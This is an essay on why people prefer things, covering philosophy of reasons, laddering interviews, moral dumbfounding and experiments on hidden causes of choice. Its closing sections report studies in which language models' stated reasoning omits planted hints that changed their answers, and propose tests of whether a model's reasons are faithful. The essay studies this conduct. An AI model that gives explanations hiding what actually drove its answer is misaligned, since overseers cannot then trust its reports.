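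Parfit thinks people need no reason for liking or disliking a sensation and can't be criticised for it. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and in his view neither group is making a mistake. But he thinks people can be criticised for their preferences about which pleasures and pains to have. If the woman just enjoys the look of a bright room, Hume and Parfit agree that she needs no reason to enjoy it.

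### Endorsement on reflection

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who builds on Kant, starts from the point of view of the person who has the desire. The woman notices that she wants to feel better, but she can still ask whether to act on that want, and noticing it doesn't settle the question. In the account Korsgaard developed in the 1990s, a desire gives someone a reason if, on reflection, they can endorse acting on it as a principle that fits their conception of who they are. The last preference in the chain therefore needs the person's approval but no further aim behind it.

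This explains why, when an addict wants a drug more than anything else but disowns the want, it seems wrong to treat that want as settling what he has reason to do. The Humean account doesn't explain this.

But people can endorse terrible things. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that if the will is the only source of reasons, it has too much freedom, and people could will themselves reasons to maim and murder. Korsgaard answers that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's. Many philosophers doubt that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's. It is also unclear how endorsement could supply a reason. If the woman endorses her want because feeling better is good, then that goodness seems to be her reason, as Parfit would say. If she endorses it for no reason, it is hard to see why her approval should carry more authority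 than the want did.

### Picking and hard choices

Sometimes a chain of reasons stops before it reaches a basic preference. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to buy soup, and so to take a can, but no reason to take one can over the one beside it. In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking", and kept the word "choosing" for decisions people make for reasons. A shopper who is asked "Why that one?" can answer "No particular reason", and the answer is complete because the shopper didn't prefer that can to the others.

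Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is everywhere, particularly in commercial societies, where people would struggle to get through the day if they tried to choose every time. She also suggests that picking may underlie who people are at their core. This is hard to accept for the woman's last preference, because she is hardly indifferent between feeling better and feeling worse. It is more plausible for someone who took up the cello when the violin would have done equally well, and then built a life around the cello.

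A coupon worth five pence on one can would end the shopper's indifference. Ruth Chang argues that many choices aren't like this. In her example, you choose between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and judge that neither is better. Then someone adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the plain pie would have been better than the sorbet too. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, although neither was better.

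Chang argues that you are the authority on how things taste to you, so you can't simply be ignorant of which dessert is better. She concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Things on a par are roughly in the same range of value but differ in kind, as two careers or two flats can. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz say instead that the options can't be compared, and others, including John Broome, say it is indeterminate which is better. Chang objects that if the options were incomparable, nobody could choose between them rationally, yet people do seem to choose careers rationally. She also objects that if it were indeterminate which was better, it would be fine to settle the matter arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard such choices are. This second objection may not persuade someone who has agonised over two jobs and then tossed a coin.

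Suppose flat A has better light, flat B is nearer the woman's friends, and £20 off either rent wouldn't change her mind. She has plenty of reasons, but they don't settle which flat to take. Chang thinks she can then commit herself to the light, which would create a new reason to take flat A, or drift into flat A because it is less trouble, which is also rational.

The friend could ask why she committed to light and not to living near her friends. Any reason she had was presumably among those she had already weighed, and without one her commitment looks much like picking. Chang replies that commitment creates reasons and doesn't respond to them, much as stipulating what a word will mean gives it that meaning. Chang's view is less exposed than Korsgaard's to the worry about murder, because commitment counts only once other reasons have failed to decide. But on her view, nothing at this point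 in the chain made one commitment the right one.

Decision theorists have trouble describing such cases. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) argues that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is calculating how. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) proposes that the theory suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Big decisions, in her sense, transform the person who makes them. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't simply consult her basic preferences, since the decision may change them.

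### Causes beyond the last reason

A person can also answer "why?" with a cause. Anscombe's example is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." The speaker knows without observation what made her do it, but being startled didn't count in favour of knocking the cup over.

Growing up in a house with large windows would explain why the woman likes light. A biologist might add the hypothesis that her distant ancestors were safer from predators where they could see. These explanations could both be true, but neither by itself gives her a reason to go on liking light. The biologist's explanation would give her one only if she faced similar dangers.

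A preference can have causes beyond the last reason because causes don't have to be anything the person could have had in mind. Maitzen (2019), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, says that "why?" is hardly worth asking more than once or twice about which wrist to wear a watch on, whereas in science and philosophy it makes sense to keep asking as long as the questions are well posed. The choice of wrist can raise both kinds of question, since the wearer can give few reasons for it but a physiologist could spend a career studying why most people are right-handed.

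Having a cause can't be enough to discredit a preference, because every preference presumably has one, including the preference for making up one's own mind. But some causes do seem to matter more than others, as they do for beliefs. If a man learns that he believes a bridge is safe only because a hypnotist told him so, he has lost his grounds for believing it, since the hypnotist could have produced the belief whether or not the bridge was safe. The bridge may still be safe, but he needs to check.

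The implications for preferences depend on which account is right. On Hume's, a basic preference makes no claim about the world, so its history can undermine only the beliefs attached to it. If the woman likes bright rooms partly because her grandmother told her that dark ones cause tuberculosis, she should drop the belief, and the liking may or may not go with it. On Parfit's account, her simple enjoyment of brightness is also safe. But if she thinks a tidy home is admirable, and learns that her parents trained her to think so for their own convenience, she has been relying on something like the hypnotist and should reconsider what is good about tidiness. For Korsgaard, the question is whether she can still endorse the preference now that she knows its history.

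Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, is a harder case for a Humean. Similarly, a woman who could never afford a light flat might come to prefer dark ones. If her new preference is real and consistent, a Humean has no obvious ground for criticising it. Yet if she learned how she came to have it, she might well disown it, and most people would think she was right to reconsider.

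It seems reasonable to re-examine a preference when its cause would have produced it whatever the thing was like. The coffee in flat A would have made a dark flat pleasant too, so it makes sense for the woman to visit again when nobody is making any. Her years of enjoying bright rooms don't give her the same reason to re-examine her preference, because that enjoyment depended on what bright rooms are like for her. Even a preference with a doubtful origin may be justified, since she may now have good reasons for it that she lacked at first.

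### Whether causes run out too

The causes of her liking for light go back to events long before there was life. According to the principle of sufficient reason, which the philosopher Leibniz made famous, every fact has an explanation, so everything in this series has one. Leibniz applied the principle to the old puzzle of a donkey midway between two equal meals. He denied that the balance could ever be perfect, because something too slight to notice would always tip the donkey one way. The same presumably applies to the shopper with the soup cans.

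One argument against the principle that every fact has an explanation combines all the facts that could have been otherwise into a single fact. If the explanation of that combined fact could also have been otherwise, it is part of the combined fact and has to explain itself. If the explanation is necessary, and a full explanation guarantees what it explains, then nothing could have been otherwise. Some defenders of the principle answer that an explanation can be complete without guaranteeing its result. Their opponents accept that some facts have no explanation.

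The woman doesn't need to settle that dispute. If Leibniz was right, every cause of her wish to feel better has its own cause, but she may still want to feel better for its own sake. If he was wrong, and the chain of causes begins with some inexplicable event in the early universe, that event gives her no reason to want to feel worse.

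## Interviews that keep asking why

The woman's friend gave up after a handful of questions, but in laddering, a method used by market researchers, a trained interviewer keeps going. The method goes back to a 1965 dissertation by the psychologist Dennis Hinkle, who asked people which of two opposite descriptions they would rather fit, and then why. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*, the method has no formal instructions, but the answers usually end in a statement of the person's values. Hinkle thought people would resist changing these values more than anything lower on the ladder.

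Philosophers have argued about where a chain of reasons could stop, and laddering interviews show where people actually stop when an interviewer keeps asking them why.

### From flavoured crisps to self-esteem

*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) sets out the procedure that most market researchers follow. To find a preference to ask about, the interviewer can name three products and ask how two of them are alike and differ from the third, or have the respondent rank several brands and say what makes the first better than the second. People typically come up with ten or twelve differences at most. The interviewer picks some of these, asks which side of each the respondent prefers, and then asks, "Why is that important to you?" The interviewer repeats this question for each answer. A session usually takes 60 to 75 minutes.

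One woman in a study of salty snacks started from a preference for flavoured crisps. Flavoured crisps have a strong taste, and because of the strong taste she eats less. Eating less means that she doesn't get fat, which gives her a better figure, and a better figure gives her self-esteem. (Reynolds and Gutman print only the rungs of this ladder, so the joining words are a reconstruction.)

The rungs fall into three levels. An attribute is a feature of the product, such as the strong taste. A consequence is something the product does for the person, such as helping her to eat less. A value is a personal end that makes the consequences matter, in this case self-esteem. In the example of the flats, the interviewer would have classed light as an attribute and a better mood as a consequence, and would probably have kept asking after "it feels better" to find a value.

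In Reynolds and Gutman's example about wine coolers, which are bottled drinks of wine and fruit juice, every ladder ends in accomplishment, family, belonging or self-esteem. This doesn't show that these are basic preferences, because the interviewers know the three levels before they start and treat a value as the proper end of a ladder. If a respondent stays at a consequence for too long, they drop the topic or come back to it later. An interviewer could still ask the snack eater why she wants self-esteem, and she might say that it makes her better company, or that it just feels good. Her ladder ends where the interviewer stopped asking, so she may have had further reasons.

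### What the interviewer does about "I just like it"

Many respondents run out of answers well before they reach a value. Reynolds and Gutman think these respondents often have a reason they haven't put into words, and recommend several ways to draw it out. They print verbatim transcripts, which let readers examine how the prompts affect the answers.

One respondent liked the carbonation in a wine cooler but saw no benefit in it. When the interviewer asked why he liked it, he said, "No particular reason." Anscombe would have considered that a complete answer, but the interviewer waited silently. "Come to think of it," the respondent went on, carbonation makes the drink crisp and refreshing. A few questions later he described it as a reward for finishing a chore, and the researchers had a ladder from carbonation to accomplishment. The silence may have given him time to notice something true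 about himself, or he may have found it awkward and filled it, and he would have said "Come to think of it" in either case.

Another respondent said he always bought the 12-ounce bottle "out of habit". The interviewer then asked why he didn't buy the 16-ounce one, a technique called negative laddering. He said that it would get warm before he finished it, that he would have to throw some away, and that he was responsible for the family budget. These are good reasons to choose the smaller bottle, and they may have started the habit, but his first answer could still be right about why he buys it now.

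A third man preferred a wine cooler after work for its full-bodied taste. When the interviewer asked what was so good about that, he said he just liked it, and that a satisfying drink felt good after hard work. The interviewer then asked what he would drink if there were no coolers, and why a cooler was better. He answered that he found it hard to stop drinking beer, whereas coolers filled him up, and that if he drank all evening he fell asleep before he could talk to his wife. He had given one reason for liking the taste and another for not drinking beer. The published ladder combines them into a single chain from full-bodied taste to good family life, although he never said that the taste had anything to do with his marriage.

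In the oddest case, a respondent drank coolers at a friend's parties "just because they have them". The interviewer asked why the friends served them, and the respondent guessed that the friends wanted to impress people and that this was "probably related to their self-esteem". The resulting ladder ended in self-esteem, although the respondent was talking about the friends' self-esteem.

Interviewers can also tell the respondent something personal about themselves to make an embarrassing subject easier to discuss. Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option and say the personal fact is usually made up. AQR's *Laddering*, a short definition for qualitative researchers, warns that laddering can be intrusive and stressful. Even with all these prompts, about a quarter of respondents don't get beyond one ladder.

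### Whether people have a ladder to find

An interviewer who only asks what a thing is good for will mostly hear answers that lead in one direction. If a respondent says that a good career brings self-esteem, the interviewer doesn't ask whether self-esteem also brings a good career. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, therefore suspected that laddering itself produces the hierarchy it seems to reveal.

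To test this, they first held ordinary laddering interviews with twenty Dutch students about what they wanted from an employer. They then used a questionnaire to ask other students about every pair of the eleven goals most often named as ends, in both directions. For example, they asked whether feeling fine leads to personal development, and whether personal development leads to feeling fine. If goals form a ladder, people who say yes to one of these questions should tend to say no to the other.

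The 136 students who completed the questions tended instead to accept a link more often when they also accepted its reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga compared each student's odds of accepting a link when the student accepted the reverse link with the odds when the student rejected it. A ratio of 1 would mean the two answers were unrelated, and a ladder should give a ratio below 1. The average student's ratio was about 3.3, after allowing for how readily each student said yes and how many links each goal attracted. Of the 126 students for whom the calculation worked, 70 leaned towards two-way links, 45 towards one-way links, and 11 neither way. Employees of a Dutch software company, answering similar questions about their work, also leaned towards two-way links on average.

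This is weaker evidence about motives than it may look, because the students may have been correctly reporting that many good things promote one another. Exercise and sleep promote each other, for example, but a particular man may exercise in order to sleep without sleeping in order to exercise. The result still removes one argument for a hierarchy, since a laddering interview would have produced one-way ladders from these students whether or not their goals were arranged that way.

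Van Rekom and Wierenga also had students rate how important each goal was. A goal's height in the map drawn from the laddering interviews had almost no correlation with its importance (−0.09). The number of links it had, in either direction, correlated strongly with importance (0.74), though with only eleven goals neither figure is precise. "Get far in your career" was fairly high in the map, but students gave it a lower rating. Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that an interview may soon reach whatever is most connected in a person's mind, and that every further "why?" then leads away from it. If so, the last answers would depend more on the interviewer's persistence than on what the respondent cares about.

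Some respondents' reasons go round in a circle, which is one of the three ways a chain of reasons can continue or end. *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) reports interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where they got their planting material. Interviewers asked why each answer mattered until the farmer reached a dead end. Some farmers wanted money to expand the farm, while others wanted to expand the farm to make money. Kilwinger and van Dam attribute this to farmers being producers, who invest part of their profit to make more. A circle like this isn't necessarily a fault in the reasoning, because the money a farmer spends on expanding is not the same money that the larger farm later earns.

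The farmers' answers also had little in common. Coders reduced them to 88 ideas with 420 direct links between them, and only one farmer made the connection in 60 per cent of those links. Researchers normally leave rare links out of the summary map, so the map depends on how they count. When Kilwinger and van Dam counted every mention of a link, 15 of the 25 values appeared on the map. When they counted each farmer only once per link, and lowered the threshold for including links to keep the maps about the same size, six appeared. Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain can appear on such a map even if no respondent gave the whole chain. A marketing report may therefore attribute a purchase to a desire to belong when nobody interviewed gave that whole series of reasons.

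### Judgements that outlast their reasons

A laddering interviewer accepts every answer and asks for another, but the interviewer in a moral dumbfounding study argues back. Moral dumbfounding means keeping a moral judgement without being able to support it, typically after each reason given for it has been rebutted.

The idea comes from an experiment reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In its best-known story, an adult brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In another, a laboratory worker cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. For comparison, participants also judged an ordinary moral dilemma about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The interviewer played devil's advocate. When participants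 objected that the siblings risked inbreeding or would damage their relationship, the interviewer could point out that they had used contraception and felt closer afterwards.

At the start, 20 per cent of participants thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others ended up saying, in effect, that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Jonathan Haidt, one of the three psychologists, concluded that a flash of revulsion had produced the judgement and that people looked for reasons afterwards.

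This famous result comes from a final sample of thirty people and a report that never went through peer review. At the end, 68 per cent still condemned the siblings, but they were not necessarily all dumbfounded, since some may simply have had an answer to the devil's advocate. McHugh (2018), in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, points out that the report gives neither the number of people it classed as dumbfounded nor a definite test for classing them.

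Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, thought most participants did have a reason, because they didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable the story's assurances were. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them (20).

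Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as the original experimenters. Twenty-one disapproved of what the siblings did. Nineteen of them heard the counterarguments, and none changed their minds. The disapproving students picked about two reasons each from a printed list before the counterarguments, and most picked none afterwards. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These results resemble dumbfounding, except that all 21 disapproving students said no when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

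Some had also given up reasons that the counterarguments didn't address. A person can object that the siblings took a terrible risk, just as one can object to drunk driving after the driver gets home safely, or can think incest is wrong in itself. Seventeen students gave a reason of one of these kinds, and 15 of them later dropped at least one. When challenged about the inconsistency, the students admitted that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had assumed they must answer as though no harm was possible, since the interviewer had told them it was "a given".

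A dumbfounding interview may therefore lead people to give fewer reasons than they have, while a laddering interview may lead them to give more than they had before they were asked.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. They counted a student as having no supporting reason only if he or she accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and thought that breaking such a norm was wrong only when it harmed someone. Of the 14 students who met both conditions, three disapproved of the siblings, and only one did so in the "stubborn and puzzled" way that the original definition requires. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* object that one is still more than none, and that this design doesn't test the original experiment's prediction of a difference between kinds of story.

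Having a reason for a judgement also doesn't show that someone made the judgement for that reason. A student who disbelieves the happy ending has a reason to disapprove of the siblings, but the disbelief may not have caused the disapproval. A person who finds the story revolting might refuse to believe that it ended well because of that revulsion. In the interviews, five of the seven students who didn't disapprove of the siblings also expected bad consequences, so that expectation alone wasn't enough to make someone disapprove. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) found in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that many participants' judgements were sensitive to how likely harm was, which comes closer to answering the causal question.

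### Later tests, and what counts as having no reason

McHugh tested whether dumbfounding was real, and concluded from three studies that experimenters can reliably produce it. Two more studies tested whether people have principles they merely fail to mention. People didn't reliably state the principles that might have guided them, or apply them consistently across cases. The inconsistency weakens the principles as justifications, by the test Gascón recommends, and makes it less likely that they led to the judgements. Another seven studies tried to make dumbfounding more or less common, for example by giving people a distracting task or prompting them with a reason. The results gave only weak support to existing explanations of dumbfounding.

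According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, later work by McHugh and colleagues found the effect in samples from China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East. The story about the siblings tends to produce it most often in Western samples, while the one about the laboratory worker did so in the Chinese sample. In the other two samples it was the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Somebody dies in that story whatever happens, so dumbfounding can't depend entirely on stories in which nobody gets hurt.

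All these rates depend on what counts as failing to give a reason. McHugh counts people who admit that they have none, which is uncontroversial, but also suggests counting people who say "It's just wrong" or "Because it's incest", arguing that this doesn't answer the question. Royzman and colleagues asked six students who had said things like this to elaborate, and all six turned out to mean that such acts break a moral rule or are wrong in themselves. If a chain of moral reasons may stop somewhere, it could presumably stop there. We therefore can't tell from the words alone whether a person who says "Because it's incest" has reached the last reason or failed to find one.

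### From condemning siblings to choosing flats

Dumbfounding studies concern moral judgements, which differ in some ways from preferences. In The Believer's *An Interview with Jonathan Haidt*, Haidt suggests that moral and aesthetic judgements work alike, except that people have to justify the moral ones. Someone who condemns the siblings implies that other people should condemn them too, and so owes those people an explanation. The woman who enjoys bright rooms doesn't require anyone else to enjoy them, so she needn't be embarrassed if she can't say why she does, and it would be strange to tell her to stop.

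Choosing a flat involves more than enjoying a room, though, and something like dumbfounding could happen there. Suppose her friend measures the light in both flats and finds no difference. If she still wants flat A and can't say why, he may suspect that something else, such as the coffee, attracted her all along. But she may not trust his light meter, just as the students didn't trust the story. He would need to ask what she believes about the light separately from asking her to defend her choice.

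Even if she does believe him, light may still have played a part in the choice. Royzman and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which people read case studies suggesting that risk-taking made someone a better, or a worse, firefighter. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but the participants went on judging much as if it were sound. The belief that the evidence had caused persisted without it. A preference might likewise persist after a person gives up the reason that first produced it.

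### The same interview with a language model

Both kinds of interview can record where a person's answers stopped on a particular day under a particular kind of pressure, but they can't show that any answer named the cause of the choice, because the interviewer changes only the conversation. The conversation may also change the preference itself. To test whether an answer names a cause, an experimenter would have to change only the thing it names and see whether the choice changes too. This is hard to do repeatedly with the same person, who remembers earlier choices, but easier with a language model, because the experimenter can start a fresh conversation each time.

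Laddering a model would tell us little by itself, since the model will usually output another reason for as long as someone keeps asking. Its earlier answers are also part of its input, and this alone could make the chain coherent. To measure how much the chain depends on the asking, an experimenter could tell the model in half of the conversations that "no further reason" is an acceptable answer. If chains typically stop after three answers in those conversations and after nine in the others, the last six depended largely on how the question was put. The experimenter could also ask about each pair of answers in separate conversations and in both directions, as van Rekom and Wierenga did with students.

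A test of whether the chain of reasons was faithful would have to examine every link. Suppose a model recommends flat A to a tenant and gives three answers as the interviewer keeps asking why: the flat is lighter, light lifts the tenant's mood, and cheerful people work better. If making the flats equally light changes the recommendation, then light made a difference, which supports the first answer but leaves the other two untested. To test the second, the experimenter would keep flat A lighter but tell the model that this tenant's mood doesn't depend on light. If the model was favouring light because of its effect on mood, the extra light should now count for much less.

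As an invented example, the model might choose flat A in 80 of 100 conversations when it is lighter, and in 50 when the flats are equally light. If it still chooses flat A 80 times for the tenant whose mood doesn't depend on light, then light influenced the choice but the stated reason for caring about light apparently didn't. The experimenter would also need a comparison with an irrelevant added sentence, such as one saying that the tenant's mood doesn't depend on the colour of the front door, because any extra sentence might shift the result. Testing the third answer would require another version, in which the tenant works equally well in any mood.

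A dumbfounding test would need similar controls. If a model withdraws a moral judgement after a good counterargument, the experimenter should check whether it also does so after a bad one, because it may be giving way to any disagreement. If the model keeps its judgement, the experimenter should ask it in a separate conversation what would probably happen to the people in the story. A model that predicts a ruined relationship, after agreeing in the first conversation that no harm was done, would be in much the same position as Royzman's students.

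## Experiments that plant a hidden cause

Psychologists have often started from a cause instead of testing a stated reason. They change something that people are unlikely to name, check that the change shifts choices, and then look for it in people's explanations.

A letting agent could plant a hidden cause by showing the same two flats to 200 people and brewing coffee in flat A for a randomly chosen half of them. If 60 of the 100 visitors who smell coffee choose flat A, compared with 45 of the 100 who don't, the coffee changed about 15 choices. If all 60 explain their choice by the light or the kitchen, about 15 of them have left out something that made the difference.

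The agent can't tell which 15 people took flat A because of the coffee. The other 45 would have taken it anyway, and their answers about the light may be accurate. The experiment identifies the cause by comparing groups, but each explanation comes from one person who saw only one version of the flat. Many disputes about these experiments stem from this mismatch.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

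The best-known experiment of this kind came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they tried and failed to influence shoppers with the smell of garments, but noticed that choices depended on where each garment was in the row. In one survey, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The interviewer asked each person which article was of the best quality, and then why they had chosen it.

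In both surveys people favoured the right-most article. They chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Wilson later gave the shares for the four positions, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually with a worried glance.

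Those percentages correspond to about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, where an even split would have put 13 at each position. Moving 11 of the 52 people would turn the even split into the observed one, so position may have changed only about a fifth of the choices. Many of the people who denied its influence may therefore have been right about themselves, but any who said their pair was better made were wrong.

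In another study, Nisbett and Wilson tried to estimate how many people a planted cause had influenced. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words and later name things such as a detergent. They expected students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" to think of Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

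The students who reported an influence were not necessarily the ones the word pairs had affected. If each group had 100 students and the pair raised the number of Tide answers from 10 to 20, it would have produced about ten of them. If five students reported an influence, the "awareness ratio", as the researchers call it, would be five divided by ten, or 50 per cent. In the actual study, the ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent across the eight target words. For some words, far more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected, so at least some of the reports look like guesses.

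People also named causes that had no effect. In a third study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

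Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these results don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for everyday choices. They also admit that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that many of those they expected to make no difference did.

### What an observer would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people can't observe what caused a choice, they can still explain it fluently by working out what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked his private information to confirm that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

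If that is right, an outsider who knows only the situation should give much the same reasons. The stockings study had no outsiders, but some of the others did. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, said how such details would affect their own ratings.

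The two groups gave very similar accounts, which correlated at 0.89 for how much they liked the applicant and 0.99 for how intelligent they thought she was (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The readers' accounts of their intelligence ratings closely matched the real effects of the details (0.94), but the outsiders' accounts were just as accurate (0.98). The readers' accounts of their liking did not match the real effects (−0.31), and their accounts of how they rated the applicant's sympathy and flexibility were only slightly more accurate (0.14 and 0.11).

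Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is a test for privileged access, meaning information about one's own states that an observer with the same inputs would lack. The test is demanding but seems right, because an accurate report may otherwise be a guess that anyone could have made.

The evidence from the job application is weaker than the correlations suggest. The correlations compare average accounts of only five details, so a single detail could change them a good deal. The averages also don't show whether any particular reader knew how she had reacted. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. They think the claim that outsiders always do as well is far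 too strong.

### Whether "it seemed better" was a true report

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. According to the abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, they objected to the statistical tests and the definition of causality, and argued that no evidence could have refuted the claim. The last objection is understandable, because a wrong explanation can be taken as evidence that people lack access to their own minds, while a right one can be dismissed as a lucky guess. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, because it would count against the claim if people consistently did better than observers.

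Newell and Shanks develop another of Smith and Miller's arguments, about how position affected the choice. Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, usually from left to right. A shopper might follow the rule of preferring each new pair unless it was worse than the last. Because all the pairs were identical, this rule would lead her to the right-most one. She could then truthfully say that she had judged by quality, because her rule was about quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

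Taken strictly, this rule would have sent everyone to the right-most pair, but only 40 per cent chose it. A looser version fits better, in which the shopper compares each new pair with her current favourite, and small accidents of light or touch make either one equally likely to seem better. To be chosen, the last pair has to win one comparison, the third has to win two, and the first and second have to win three each. From left to right, that gives 12.5, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent, against Wilson's 12, 17, 31 and 40. With 52 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. This doesn't prove that the shoppers chose in this way, but it does mean that a strong lean to the right needs no liking for the right-hand side, and that each shopper's pair may really have seemed better when she compared it.

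The shoppers also denied that position had affected them. Newell and Shanks think that this was correct too, because position was not part of the rule. That seems too generous. If the order of comparison produced the result, then position did make a difference, because many shoppers would have taken a different pair had the stockings been in a different order. A shopper could therefore have been right about her motivating reason but wrong about the cause of her choice.

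*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends the shoppers. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that introspection, the observation of one's own mind, is only supposed to reveal the process. On this view, the experiment doesn't cast doubt on the shopper's knowledge of how she decided. That may be so, but people who ask "why did you choose that?" often want to know the causes too.

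In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) theorise that people can report what they are attending to now and what they have just had in short-term memory. A shopper who saw only one arrangement of stockings can't remember how she would have reacted to another, so she can only infer whether position affected her choice. Ericsson and Simon also complain that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked the question too late. This complaint hardly applies to the stockings study, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as the shopper had chosen.

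The theory may also explain why people sometimes forget a hint. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier set people a problem that they could solve by making a hanging cord swing like a pendulum, and gave them a hint by setting a cord in motion. Many later failed to mention the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step reported the hint, while those who left it out said that the solution had come to them in a single step. Perhaps the hint passed through their minds too quickly to leave a memory.

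Ericsson and Simon trust people's reports more when they are made during the task. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated their rule before placing each card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But they were reporting what they were about to do, which is easier than reporting what made them do it.

In a reply to Newell and Shanks's review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the questions researchers use to measure awareness, but they think the review understates that evidence. They add that, given how the mind is organised, people can probably use some information they cannot report.

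*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, describes two field studies of the position effect, one of diners taking chopsticks from three bins in a campus cafeteria and one of identical products on supermarket shelves. Studies like these can test whether people favour one side, but not whether they know they do, because nobody asks them for a reason. Newell and Shanks base their criticism on the original reports and mention no direct replication of the stockings study that included the interviews. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on an experiment with 52 participants for half a century.

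### Hints in a model's question

In such experiments on language models, researchers usually plant a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question and ask the question with and without the hint. They have recently focused mostly on reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before answering the user.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of reasoning models and found that they acknowledged hints in 69.7 per cent of cases by one method of counting and 82.6 per cent by another. Every family was less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. A social-pressure hint might be a user saying she thinks the answer is C, while a rule-breaking hint might be an answer key the model was not supposed to have.

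The two figures differ because it is hard to say what counts as acknowledging a hint. One method used a language model as a judge, and the other combined a search for telltale wording with a second model. Their results differed by 43 percentage points for hints based on a user's opinion, and by 33 for hints meant to keep the model consistent with an earlier answer. A sentence such as "The user suggests C, but I should check" mentions the hint and appears to set it aside. If the model then answers C because of the hint, one method might count the sentence as acknowledging the hint and the other might not.

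This line of research began in 2023 with a paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version of their experiment, the prompt contained several solved examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, were then more likely to choose (A) on a new question, even when it was wrong. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers checked 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

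One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model wrote that Rooney plays soccer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With the bias towards "implausible", it wrote that the eighteen probably referred to a yard line in some other sport. The position of an option in a list had changed the model's answer, as the position of the stockings had changed people's choices, but both of the model's explanations were about sport.

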